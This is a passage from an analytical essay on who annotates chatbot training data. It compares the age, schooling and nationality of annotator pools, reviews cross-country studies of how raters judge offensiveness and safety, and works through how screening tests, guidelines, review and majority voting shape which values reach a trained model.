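| United States, Outlier, 2025 | 914 | 31% under 35 | 58% | 84% |

The skew towards graduates is not limited to offshore work. The Latin Americans on Toloka were less likely to be graduates than the Americans on Outlier. Williams and colleagues don't state the schooling of 31 of their 100 workers, but even if all 31 had at least a bachelor's degree, the share of graduates would be only 62%. The type of work may partly explain the difference, because Outlier recruits people for their expertise, while much of Toloka's work is open to anyone.

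A degree sets a person further apart in some countries than in others. American annotators are twice as likely as other American workers to be graduates. University education is much rarer in Kenya, so the same share of graduates in a Kenyan pool would over-represent them far more. If a developer replaces American graduates with Kenyan graduates, its annotators are as educated as before, but their experience is further from that of the population around them.

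Youth seems more specific to offshore work, since only 31% of the Americans surveyed were under 35. This comparison is tentative because the American survey covers a single platform and is three years later than the Indian and Kenyan ones. But the 2026 Kenyan survey is later still, and its respondents' average age is 27.

Some annotators in both places are economically insecure. Scale AI reports that 94% of its American annotators had other "professional or educational activities", but that figure includes retired people, full-time carers and the 16% who had only other freelance work and were looking for a job. Just 23% had a full-time job elsewhere. The American annotators are still in a different position from someone living on $200 a month in Nairobi.

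The American survey also shows why counting annotators is not enough. Of the respondents, 14% annotated for less than five hours a week and 9% for 40 or more. If we assume that respondents worked the middle of their reported band, and 45 hours in the highest band, the 47% who worked at least 20 hours supplied about three-quarters of all the hours. Most respondents with full-time jobs elsewhere worked less than 20 hours. If hours are a fair guide to the number of judgments, people who depend on the work shape the annotations more than their share of the headcount suggests. A demographic table for a training dataset should therefore report each group's share of the judgments rather than its share of the annotators.

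### Breadth and skew in numbers

When a pool gains countries and loses older people, one way to measure both changes is to calculate the effective number of groups:

effective number = 1/Σp²

Here p is each group's share of the pool, and Σ means the sum over all groups. The sum Σp² is the chance that two annotators picked at random belong to the same group, if the same annotator can be picked twice. With four equal groups that chance is one in four, so the effective number is 4. If one of the four groups makes up nearly the whole pool, the effective number is close to 1, though the developer could still advertise four groups.

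Suppose a developer has an all-American pool that is 30% young, 40% middle-aged and 30% older. It switches to a pool split equally among the United States, Kenya, India and the Philippines. The new pool is 80% young, 18% middle-aged and 2% older. The effective number of nationalities rises from 1 to 4, but the effective number of age groups falls from 1/(0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09), or about 2.9, to 1/(0.64 + 0.0324 + 0.0004), or about 1.5. The new pool is therefore much broader in nationality and much narrower in age.

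The numbers are invented, but OpenAI's surveys allow a similar calculation. Between 2020 and 2022 the effective number of nationalities among respondents doubled, from about 3.3 to 6.8. For level of schooling it stayed where it was, at about 2.5 and then 2.4. (Age does not allow a direct comparison, because OpenAI used different bands in the two years.)

A fair objection is that this treats each trait separately, when each person has a combination of traits. If the age distribution is the same in every country of the invented pool, the effective number of combined groups, such as "young Kenyans", is roughly 4 × 1.5, or about 5.9 using the unrounded figures. The American pool has 2.9, so on this count the switch is a clear gain. The better calculation depends on whether, for the purpose at hand, a young Kenyan and a young Indian differ as much as a young and an old American do. The formula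 assumes that they do. It also gives a higher number when the same people are divided into more groups, so two pools can be compared only if they use the same categories.

Likeness to a reference population needs a different measure, usually the dissimilarity index:

D = ½Σ|p − q|

q is each group's share of the reference population, and the bars mean that every difference counts as positive. The index is the share of the pool that would have to belong to a different group for the pool to match the reference population, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. If the reference population is split 30/40/30 by age, like the American pool, the four-country pool scores ½(0.50 + 0.22 + 0.28) = 0.50, meaning half of its annotators would have to be in another age group.

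We can compare the ages of OpenAI's 19 InstructGPT respondents with those of the 914 Americans on Outlier, since both surveys used almost the same age bands. The index is about 0.43. OpenAI's pool had too many people under 35 and too few in every older band. The gap is large, even if the sample of 19 makes the exact figure unreliable.

### Compared with whom?

The index depends on the reference population as much as on the pool. The same two invented pools have very different index values when measured against four possible reference populations.

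| Reference population | Trait compared | D, American pool | D, four-country pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older population (30% young, 40% middle-aged, 30% older) | Age | 0 | 0.50 |
| A younger population (60%, 30%, 10%) | Age | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Users, 85% American and 5% from each other country | Nationality | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| The four countries, each counted equally | Nationality | 0.75 | 0 |

The pool that seemed badly skewed by age is the closer match for the younger population. Adding three countries makes the match on nationality worse when the users are mostly American. Both results are valid because each is based on a comparison with a different population.

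Kenyan and American adults differ enough in age for this to matter in practice. If everyone in a workforce were under 35, its index for age would be about 0.46 against Kenyan adults, a little over half of whom are under 35, and about 0.70 against American adults, only about 30% of whom are. Offshore annotators are commonly described as "young" partly because they are compared with Americans rather than with adults in their own country.

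The right comparison group depends on what the developer claims. A company that says its Kenyan annotators represent a Kenyan point of view should compare them with Kenyan adults, and they will match poorly on schooling. If it claims only that hiring in Nairobi brings in a wider range of values than hiring in Ohio, it should compare them with annotators in Ohio, who are probably mostly graduates too. A company that claims its annotators represent humanity should compare them with the world's adults, and no known pool of annotators comes close to matching that group.

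Users are a convenient reference population because a company already has some data about them, but they can be a skewed group themselves, as InstructGPT's early users were. They also don't include people affected by a model they never use, such as a job applicant whose letter an employer runs through one. Almost any pool of annotators resembles some population, so a company should name its reference population before it calculates the index.

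Even a good match covers only the traits in the table. A Kenyan pool could match the country in age and sex but contain hardly any Muslims or people from the arid north, and none of these surveys would reveal it. If a group has no members in the pool, giving more weight to the other annotators cannot supply its judgments. A table of ages and degrees also cannot show whether a graduate in Nairobi and a graduate in Ohio would choose different answers when a user asks whether to defy her parents, so someone has to give both graduates the same question to find out.

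## Test whether people from different countries judge differently

Researchers have two main ways to test whether people from different countries judge differently. They can survey a sample of a country's adults about values, with questions on religion, family and morality, or they can have people in several countries rate the same comments or chatbot answers. The surveys include people who never annotate, but don't involve rating anything. The rating experiments are much closer to annotation work, though most participants are people who already do paid tasks or answer questionnaires online.

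### Annotators' compatriots and Americans

An international network of social scientists has run the World Values Survey since 1981. In the 2017 to 2022 wave, interviewers questioned about 1,200 people in each of Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela. Four of their questions are close to topics people raise with chatbots: how important religion is in life, whether children should learn obedience at home, whether homosexuality can be justified, and whether men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce.

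In a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, most Kenyans and Filipinos called religion very important in their lives, compared with fewer than half of Americans. Pew published the answers to this and related questions in *The Global God Divide* and *The Global Divide on Homosexuality Persists* (both 2020).

| Share of adults who agree | Kenya | Philippines | India | United States |
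|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in God is necessary to be moral | 95% | 96% | 79% | 44% |
| Society should accept homosexuality | 14% | 73% | 37% | 72% |

Venezuela was not in that round. When Pew asked about homosexuality there in 2013, 51% of Venezuelans favoured acceptance, against 60% of Americans.

Annotators are mostly young graduates, though, and published tables usually split answers by age or by schooling, not both. Simple arithmetic can still limit how much age could matter. A little over half of Kenyan adults are under 35. Even if every Kenyan adult who accepted homosexuality were under 35, they would make up only about 27% of that age group, far below the American figure. By the same reasoning, at least nine in ten young Kenyans think morality requires belief in God. Young Kenyans are therefore much closer to older Kenyans than to Americans on both questions.

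Graduates are too small a group for this kind of limit to be useful. Afrobarometer's surveys, which cover much of Africa, give a rough idea of their views. *Good Neighbours?* (Dulani, Sambo and Dionne, 2016) reported that only about one in five people across 33 African countries would welcome or not mind a homosexual neighbour. People with more schooling were more accepting, but most of them still objected. Kenyan graduates' views probably fall between those of other Kenyans and those of Americans, but closer to those of other Kenyans.

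The same is probably true of views on obedience and women's right to jobs. Sociologists have long found that educated parents value obedience in children less than other parents do, and Americans value it less than people in most poorer countries. Fewer than one in ten Americans in the World Values Survey thought men had more right to a job than women. Pew's *How Indians View Gender Roles in Families and Society* (2022) found that 80% of Indians thought so, with only modest differences between younger and older adults.

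The Philippines doesn't fit this pattern. Filipinos as a whole are as accepting of homosexuality as Americans, so there is no gap for young graduates to fall into, yet on God and morality they answer like Kenyans. A developer who hires in Manila may get judgments that look American on one topic and nothing like American on the next. (The wording of the question matters as well. A devout Catholic could say that society should accept gay people and also that homosexuality is never justified.)

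Survey samples include too few young urban graduates to give exact figures for them. If they make up one in twenty of a sample of 1,200, there are only 60 of them, and the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. That is too wide to place them precisely between two populations, unless the populations differ as much as Kenyans and Americans do on homosexuality.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the values of 4,309 people in 21 countries who closely resemble annotators. They were recruited through an online panel and had to rate their own English as highly proficient. The researchers sorted them into six groups by their answers to 36 questions about morality. The group that agreed most strongly, including on deference to authority and on purity, came mostly from India and Singapore, sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries. The group that agreed least came mostly from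 Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand, and East Asia. Participants' moral views clearly differed even though they all had good English and internet access. However, the first group also agreed most strongly about care and equality, so part of the pattern may be a habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire proposes, which is more common in some countries than in others.

### Indian and American raters of chatbot safety

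A person's belief about God doesn't determine how she will rate a chatbot's answer, so experiments are needed too. The best-known one on chatbots is *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), in which 173 raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations where people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, compared with the three to five that annotation projects typically collect.

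*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) compared the two countries using one round of this work, with 52 raters in India and 44 in the United States. Each rater answered 24 questions about the chatbot's last reply, such as whether it was harmful or unfairly biased, with "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". The researchers measured the distance between each pair of raters' answers, which averaged 0.0297 for Americans and 0.0644 for Indians. They coded every answer as three yes-or-no entries, 72 in all, so one differing answer changes two entries. On the usual definition of this distance, two Americans differed on average on about 1.1 of the 24 questions, and two Indians on about 2.3.

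Indians agreed with each other less, which doesn't mean they were stricter or more lenient. The gap also depended on which of two pools the researchers recruited from. Two Indians from the first pool differed on about 1.6 questions on average, the same as two Americans from the second. The second pool had only 12 people from each country, so its figures are uncertain. Still, a buyer who compared a Bangalore supplier with an Ohio one could easily mistake a difference between suppliers for a difference between countries.

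Raters also disagreed with themselves. Nineteen people judged some of the same conversations in two rounds four months apart. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Some of the apparent disagreement between countries must be this sort of inconsistency.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) combined these ratings with a third, all-American round, for a total of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. Its statistical model could separate the effects of ethnicity, sex, age and education. Ethnicity made no clear difference on its own, but it did in combination with sex. South Asian women were considerably more likely than White raters to withhold a "safe" rating, while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. A developer who added "Asian women"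 to a pool without distinguishing between these groups could shift its ratings in either direction.

The model included raters' ethnicity but not their country, so it can't separate the effect of living in India from that of having South Asian ancestry. Raters within one country can also differ widely. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. Among raters in the United States, 70% of Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

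### Offensive and hateful comments

The D3CODE participants also each rated 35 social media comments from a collection of about 4,500, on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, found that average ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex and social status. Giving half of the participants a definition of extreme offensiveness narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

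The gaps are smaller than readers might expect from "25 of 28". Arab participants were the strictest, averaging 1.19 on what appears to be a 0-to-4 scale, and participants in Oceania and East Asia were the most lenient, averaging 0.80. Individual ratings varied so much that this 0.39-point gap, the largest, is only about 0.29 standard deviations.

Indian participants gave some of the highest ratings and Chinese participants by far the lowest, so the regions also don't divide neatly into Western and non-Western. One comment asked whether Americans' growing support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most raters in North America, India, Latin America and the Arab countries found it offensive, while most in Western Europe, Oceania, East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa did not. Some regions had as few as three raters per comment, so this result is not a sound basis for conclusions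 about religion in Africa.

CREHate, a dataset of hate speech judgments, has a similar weakness. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) had people in the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa label 1,580 posts. Five people in each country judged each post, and the majority judgment became that country's label. All five countries' labels matched on only 56.2% of the posts, and the labels from the two countries furthest apart differed on 26%.

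Panels of five would often disagree even if the countries were identical. Suppose that 70% of people in every country would call a certain post hateful. A panel of five then has an 84% chance of producing a majority for "hateful", and two such panels will reach different verdicts 27% of the time. Chance produces less disagreement on the many posts that are more clear-cut, and Lee and colleagues found statistically significant differences between countries. The 26% therefore reflects both culture and chance.

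To address this problem, *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2025) had people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China judge 300 memes, each translated into the local language. It then compared the national panels with panels of randomly mixed nationality. Panels from different countries agreed 74% of the time on average, significantly less than the mixed panels did. The American and Indian panels agreed least, at 67%. This is better evidence that nationality itself matters, at least for hateful memes.

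For contrast, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, asked annotators in India and Nigeria which of two short stories was more like a third. The two groups agreed on 86 of 100 cases, while guessing would have produced about 50. High agreement is expected because the question involves little moral judgment, but the researchers didn't report how often two Nigerians would have agreed.

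None of these experiments asked Kenyans, Filipinos or Venezuelans to judge the same material as Americans. The nearest substitutes in D3CODE are Ghanaians and Nigerians for Kenyans, and Argentines, Brazilians and Mexicans for Venezuelans. Most of the experiments also measure what people find offensive, whereas much of RLHF consists of choosing between two acceptable answers. PRISM and Community Alignment, which contain such choices from several countries, are closer to that task, but they are mainly used to remedy narrow annotator pools.

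### From one rater to a whole pool

A critic could accept these averages and still doubt that nationality matters much. Assuming that an Indian annotator is strict because Indians are strict on average would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's traits from a group's. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested such inferences by training models to predict how individual Americans would label toxic comments, using each person's age, gender, education or sexual orientation. The predictions were no better than when the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

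That test did not include nationality, but Davani and colleagues found a similar result for it when they divided the variation in the D3CODE ratings by source. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation, differences between countries for 2.9%, and differences between regions for 0.7%. The rest came from differences between the comments and from variation the model could not explain. Geography accounts for about 8% of the variation between people, so knowing a rater's country helps rather little in predicting their ratings.

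A developer buys thousands of ratings from many people, so it doesn't care about any one rater. Averaging over a large pool of Brazilian raters cancels out individual differences, because unusually strict raters offset unusually lenient ones, but it doesn't remove the national difference, which everyone in the pool shares.

We can check this reply with the same figures. Call the geographic part of the variation C, which is 2.9% + 0.7% = 3.6%, and the individual part I, which is 39.5%. Suppose that we recruit many panels, each from a single country, and calculate how strict each panel is on average over a large number of comments. With n people on a panel, the individual part shrinks to I/n and the geographic part stays at C, so

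share of the variation between panels due to geography = C/(C + I/n)

| People on each panel | Share due to geography |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 11 | 50% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The critic and the defender of nationality are therefore both right. Nationality is a poor guide to one annotator, but a very good guide to how average strictness will differ between two pools of a thousand. The number of people matters here, not the number of ratings, because a million ratings from the same three annotators would still reflect those three.

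A predictable difference between regions can still be too small to matter, and small average differences mostly affect contested cases. The largest regional gap is 0.29 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve and 90% of the lenient region would call a comment offensive, about 94% of the strict region would, and any sensible way of combining the ratings gives the same label. If 45% of the lenient region would call it offensive, about 57% of the strict region would, so a majority vote gives a different label in each region. Aroyo and colleagues found that raters split almost evenly on about a quarter of the conversations in the DICES ratings.

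This reply works better for some uses of the data than for others. When annotators label text for a filter, as Sama's workers did for OpenAI, a stricter pool produces a stricter filter. In RLHF, an annotator who finds both answers half a point more offensive than her American colleague does will still prefer the same one, so her strictness doesn't affect the reward model. Nationality affects a reward model only if people in different countries rank the answers differently, and the 3.6% doesn't measure that.

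The evidence on this point is weaker. Davani and colleagues measured how much raters agreed with people in their own region and with people elsewhere, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Raters in sub-Saharan Africa scored 0.14 among themselves and 0.10 with outsiders, so they agreed somewhat more with each other, but they still disagreed a great deal. Raters in India and Singapore scored about 0.10 on both measures. Indian raters were among the strictest on average, but they apparently agreed with each other about which comments were worse hardly more than they agreed with everyone else.

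### The people who take part

These experiments may understate how much whole populations differ. D3CODE's English requirement alone ruled out most Indians. The researchers tried to recruit older people, but only one in ten sub-Saharan participants was 50 or over, and six in ten were 30 or younger. The comments were also in English and came from existing datasets that contain little about politics or social groups outside the English-speaking world. Davani and colleagues did not analyse caste, for example. Two Indians who agree about an insult to American Christians might disagree sharply about one aimed at Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy.

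This narrowness is partly an advantage for someone buying annotation, because suppliers hire much the same kind of people as the experiments did. The experiments are therefore a better guide to whether a supplier's workers would judge differently from Americans than to whether those workers would judge like their compatriots. They suggest that annotators from different countries still differ somewhat after all the filtering, while the values surveys suggest that the filtering removes much of the range of values within each country.

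Two other features of D3CODE could distort the comparison. The researchers chose half of the comments because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so differences would probably be smaller on ordinary material. Participants could also say that they didn't understand a comment. North Americans and Western Europeans did so for about 6% of comments, but sub-Saharan Africans for only 2%. It seems unlikely that Nigerians and Ghanaians understood the comments better than Americans did. Some may have guessed rather than admit confusion, which would make their ratings more erratic than their opinions.

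### Why three raters are not enough

The newest study with Kenyan annotators shows how hard it is to learn about a country from a small panel. For *GENDIS* (2026), Koch, Tonneau and colleagues hired three people each in India, Kenya and Nigeria to label YouTube comments' attitudes to gender as negative, positive or neutral. Each panel labelled 3,200 comments from channels associated with its own country. The three Nigerians agreed with each other much less than the other panels did. On 18.9% of the comments that most of them considered gender-related, no two chose the same label, compared with 3.1% in Kenya and 1.0% in India.

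The Nigerian and Kenyan panels judged different comments, so the Nigerian panel may have disagreed more because its comments were more ambiguous, not because Nigerians are more divided about gender. Koch and colleagues mention short phrases such as "big boy" and "man must hustle", which could be praise, a stereotype or plain description. Even if the comments had been identical, one annotator with unusual views could have caused much of the disagreement. The researchers recruited all nine annotators through professional networks and warn that other well-informed panels could reasonably have labelled the comments differently.

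Like GENDIS, *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI models respect local laws and customs in six Asian countries, used three local raters for each answer checked. Three people are too few to show what a country thinks about a question on which its people disagree, though they may be enough to catch a model breaking a custom that nearly every local person knows, such as by recommending a clock as a gift in Taiwan, where it suggests a funeral.

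The D3CODE figures show how unreliable such a comparison would be. Suppose we recruit three people from the strictest region and three from the most lenient, and all six rate the same very large set of comments. Individuals differ so much that the panel from the stricter region would rate more leniently more than a quarter of the time. Adding a fourth person to each panel would help only a little. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this largest gap at the usual standard of statistical significance, we would need about 75 people from each region, and more for a typical pair of countries.

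## Check whether instructions and quality control leave room for annotators' values

Annotators' different judgments cannot affect a model if the annotation procedure removes those differences. In the earlier example, a user asks whether to accept a job abroad against her parents' wishes. Suppose an annotator in Manila prefers answer B, which gives those wishes great weight. Before her choice can train a reward model, she may have to pass a screening test, apply written guidelines, accept the client's answers to her questions, pass hidden test items and a review, and win a vote. OpenAI's 2022 procedure for InstructGPT is the best-documented case for chatbots, but the published account covers only some of these controls. Field studies of annotation firms provide evidence about the others.

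### Screening for agreement

OpenAI's screening test asked candidates to flag sensitive text and rank several answers to the same prompt. The sensitive text included political and judgmental material as well as sexual and violent passages. OpenAI's researchers did both tasks themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored those replies out of 7. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on the flagging and the rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the writing.

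Whether such a test excludes people with different values depends on how many of its items involve value judgments. Suppose a candidate agrees with the researchers on 85% of ordinary items but takes the opposite view on every item about family duty or religion. If those items make up 10% of the test, she scores 0.9 × 85%, or 76.5%, and passes. If they make up 20%, she scores 68% and fails. An equally careful candidate who shares the researchers' values scores 85% on either test. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many of their items involved value judgments.

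The screening doesn't seem to have produced an unusually like-minded group, though. The roughly 40 contractors who made the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same vendors, without screening them, to evaluate the finished model, and they agreed 77.3% of the time.

An agreement rate of 73% leaves more room for disagreement than it may seem to. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so 73% is slightly less than halfway from chance to unanimity. We would see this rate if everyone agreed on 45% of the comparisons and split evenly on the rest, or if every comparison divided people about 84 to 16. Some of that disagreement comes from hard comparisons rather than differing values. On an earlier OpenAI project, which involved judging summaries, the researchers also agreed with one another only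 about 73% of the time.

### What the guidelines settle

In its guidelines, OpenAI asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. It told annotators to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If one response to a dangerous request was useful and the other was a refusal, annotators were therefore supposed to choose the useful one when producing training data and the refusal in the final evaluations, whatever they thought themselves.

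Instructions can also have unintended effects on the model. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. For example, when asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately.

For some items, the instructions settle the answer for any annotator who follows them. The guidelines for the final evaluations discuss a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. Under these guidelines, the answer should reject the false premise, and a reply that the reasons are "not totally clear" is wrong. Annotators must make the same choice whether they detest Clinton or admire her, so the developer's choice of whom to hire shouldn't affect the result on this item.

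In the question about the job abroad, by contrast, neither answer states a falsehood, insults anyone or encourages a crime. The guidelines count social harm as harm, but people disagree about whether a daughter does more harm by defying her parents or by giving up the job. For borderline cases, the guidelines tell annotators to consider which answer they would rather receive from an assistant trying to help them, and to use their "best judgment". The annotator in Manila can therefore choose B and a colleague in Ohio can choose A while both follow the instructions. They could also call it a tie, but OpenAI left ties out of the reward model's training data, so their views would then have no effect.

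Questions of this second kind were rare. Annotators marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as requests for opinionated content and about 1% as requests for a moral judgment, although they did not check every prompt. Differences in moral outlook therefore probably had little effect on most of OpenAI's comparisons.

Developers rarely publish their current guidelines. Futurism describes a set that Inc. magazine found from Surge AI, a large data-labelling company that hires contractors to help train chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. Surge last updated these guidelines in July 2024. They covered topics including medical advice, hate speech and violence, but still left difficult decisions to contractors.

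A guideline can also settle a political question in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft Chinese standard for annotating generative AI data as *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*. The draft treats censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety. An annotator who followed it would have to label such criticism unsafe even if she agreed with it, so her labels would reflect the government's values rather than her own. China issued a final version of the standard in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of it.

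### Who answers the annotator's questions

When OpenAI's annotators were unsure about a case, they could ask the researchers in a shared chat room. OpenAI kept the team small partly to make such close communication easier. If the annotator in Manila asked there how much weight parents' wishes deserve, one reply could settle the matter for everyone who read it. Partly because of these replies, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences too. They added that the instructions, who gave them, and the fact that the work was paid had all influenced the annotators' preferences.

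Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied how annotation firms handle such questions. In mid-2019 they observed a firm in Buenos Aires that employed young people from poor neighbourhoods and one in Sofia that gave work to refugees and migrants from the Middle East. They also analysed 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers, including managers of firms in Iraq, Kenya and India.

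At the Buenos Aires firm, annotators took their questions to a reviewer, who could pass them to a team leader, then to a quality analyst and finally to the client. Workers at both firms resolved doubts much more often by asking a superior than by talking to each other. One reviewer recalled being certain that she had read a project's instructions correctly, but when the client corrected her work, she concluded that she had been wrong. When Miceli and colleagues asked people at the firms to define quality, nearly everyone said, in some form, that it meant doing what the client expects.

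One project suggests that annotators may try to guess what a client wants even when they are free to use their own judgment. A potential client asked the Buenos Aires team to count the vehicles in footage of a petrol station and to devise its own way of classifying them. Team members wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category, and several worried about not knowing what the client wanted. Their quality analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value most. The project was a trial for a contract, so the team had an unusually strong reason to please the client.

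One project at the Sofia firm was much closer to a value judgment. A client wanted faces in photographs sorted by sex, age and ethnicity, and the permitted ethnicities were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". The list had no category for Arabs, Kurds or Persians, although about 98% of the firm's workers were refugees from the Middle East. The annotator who managed the project said nobody had asked him a question about it. The firm's founder said that when in doubt, they usually obeyed the client.

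Miceli and colleagues conclude that clients impose their categories through the hierarchy and that workers come to see those categories as natural. Some of the interviews also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the workers may have found the task easy and not wanted to debate it, especially in English, which many of them spoke with difficulty. Either way, the finished data sorted people into the client's seven groups, and nothing in it would have shown that Middle Eastern workers had done the sorting.

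### Test items and review

Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, provide the most detailed account of quality control in India. Between December 2020 and July 2021, they interviewed 25 annotators there, 10 people who ran or managed annotation projects in several countries, and 12 practitioners who used annotated data. The Indian firms had one quality analyst for every four or five annotators, and these analysts checked every label in every file. A senior analyst then checked a random sample, and a manager made a final check before delivery. By then the data was usually about 98% accurate, and some annotators said their firms allowed no errors.

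One practitioner's team hid test items among the ordinary tasks to find annotators who were struggling. Someone has to decide the right answer to each test item in advance. If the tests include only clear-cut cases, like the Clinton question, the annotator in Manila can pass them and still choose B on the job question. If they include the job question with A as the right answer, she loses marks for a judgment that the guidelines left to her. She can't tell which items are tests, so she then has a reason to guess the client's answer on every similar question, particularly if she fears losing the work. A few test items could therefore change the ratings on many ordinary tasks.

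Reviewers can also enforce unwritten rules. One client rejected a batch of street images because the annotators hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction the original guidelines didn't mention. An annotator objected that the distinction was sometimes pointless, for example where a fence would keep the car away from the grass. His superiors dismissed the objection as laziness. Wang and colleagues argue that when accuracy is the only measure of quality, annotators' skills and perspectives are given no weight.

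Most of the annotators interviewed labelled images for self-driving cars, where strict standards are easy to justify and few labels depend on values. A 98% accuracy target would have a much stronger effect on comparisons of chatbot answers. When two annotators choose different answers, at most one can match the official answer. OpenAI's annotators disagreed about 27% of the time, so their average accuracy against any set of official answers could not have been above about 86.5%, which is 100% minus half of 27%. If two annotators each match the official answers 98% of the time, they must agree with each other at least 96% of the time. A supplier that reports 98% accuracy on contested moral questions has therefore removed nearly all the disagreement among its annotators. A buyer who wants a range of values should be worried by such a figure, though buyers usually take it as a sign of quality.

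A buyer can check how review changes annotators' answers by asking the supplier to keep each annotator's first answer along with the final one. If annotators in Manila and Ohio differ in their first answers but not in the final ones, the reviewers have removed the difference.

### What a vote does to a minority

When several annotators judge the same item, the developer often keeps only the majority's answer. If a share p of a large pool prefers answer B, the chance that B wins a vote among three randomly chosen annotators is

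P(B wins) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term is the chance that exactly two of the three choose B, and the second is the chance that all three do. If 30% of the pool prefers B, B's chance of winning is 0.189 + 0.027, or 21.6%. Larger panels make it harder for B to win. The table also shows the gap between the scores of A and B that a reward model would learn if it fitted the resulting labels exactly.

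| Annotators per comparison | Share of labels that favour B | Score gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 1.29 |
| 5 | 16.3% | 1.64 |
| 9 | 9.9% | 2.21 |

A developer that pays nine people to judge each comparison, in order to be careful, therefore ends up with a third as many minority labels as one that pays a single person. OpenAI's cheaper practice of mostly using one annotator had the side effect of keeping the minority's choices in the data. (Larger panels do have the advantage of revealing disagreement, provided the developer keeps the individual votes.)

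With single labels, the score gap of 0.85 preserves the 70/30 split, because 1/(1 + exp(−0.85)) is about 0.70. But the last step of training, in which the chatbot learns to produce high-scoring answers, can still remove the minority's view. How far it does so depends on the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. If training ran until it reached the best possible balance between score and penalty, the result would be

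final odds of A over B = starting odds × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the chatbot was at first equally likely to give either answer. With β = 1, it would end up giving A 70% of the time, exactly as the annotators did. With β = 0.1, it would give A 99.98% of the time. OpenAI used 0.02, at which the odds in favour of A are more than a billion billion to one. Real training stops well short of that limit, but it pushes in the same direction, so a chatbot can end up giving the majority's answer nearly every time even though its reward model has learned the split correctly.

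The composition of the pool still matters. Suppose that 70 of 100 annotators in Ohio prefer A, and the developer adds 100 annotators in Nairobi, of whom 25 prefer A. The combined pool favours B by 105 to 95. The score gap is now only 0.1, but with OpenAI's penalty that would make B about 150 times as likely as A. If 50 of the annotators in Nairobi had preferred A, the pool would have favoured A by 120 to 80, and the new annotators' different outlook would have had almost no effect on the answer. Adding offshore annotators can therefore reverse a chatbot's answer on questions that already divide people fairly evenly, but does very little on others. A margin as small as 105 to 95 could also arise by chance, so on the most evenly divided questions the outcome may depend on which annotators happened to see the item.

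### Can guidelines make annotators interchangeable?

A developer might say that these controls are doing their job. If the guidelines are good enough, it shouldn't matter whether an annotator lives in Manila or Ohio, just as examiners who mark to a scheme aren't expected to be demographically representative. Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Whose Ground Truth?*, a review of research on annotation, accept part of this argument. They generally want developers to take account of annotators' backgrounds, and they warn that majority votes can exclude minority views. But they also recognise that a developer may want annotators to set aside their own experience, even when rating something as subjective as offensiveness, if the labels are meant to apply a platform's policy. An annotator doing such work makes a mistake if she substitutes her own values for the policy.

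OpenAI's data provide some support for the objection. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group, so one group could have replaced another with little loss. However, Ouyang and colleagues do not say that they divided the groups by country. Also, only about 1% of the prompts asked for a moral judgment, so even complete disagreement on those would hardly have changed these percentages.

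The main reply to the objection is that guidelines don't settle every choice. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often this happens. They took 21 principles for chatbots from an earlier project that had consulted the public, and two public datasets in which people had already chosen between pairs of answers. They then used the language model GPT-4o to judge which answer in each pair each principle favoured. On 15 to 20% of the pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers, so the choice depended on which principle the annotator put first. On some other pairs, no principle favoured either answer.

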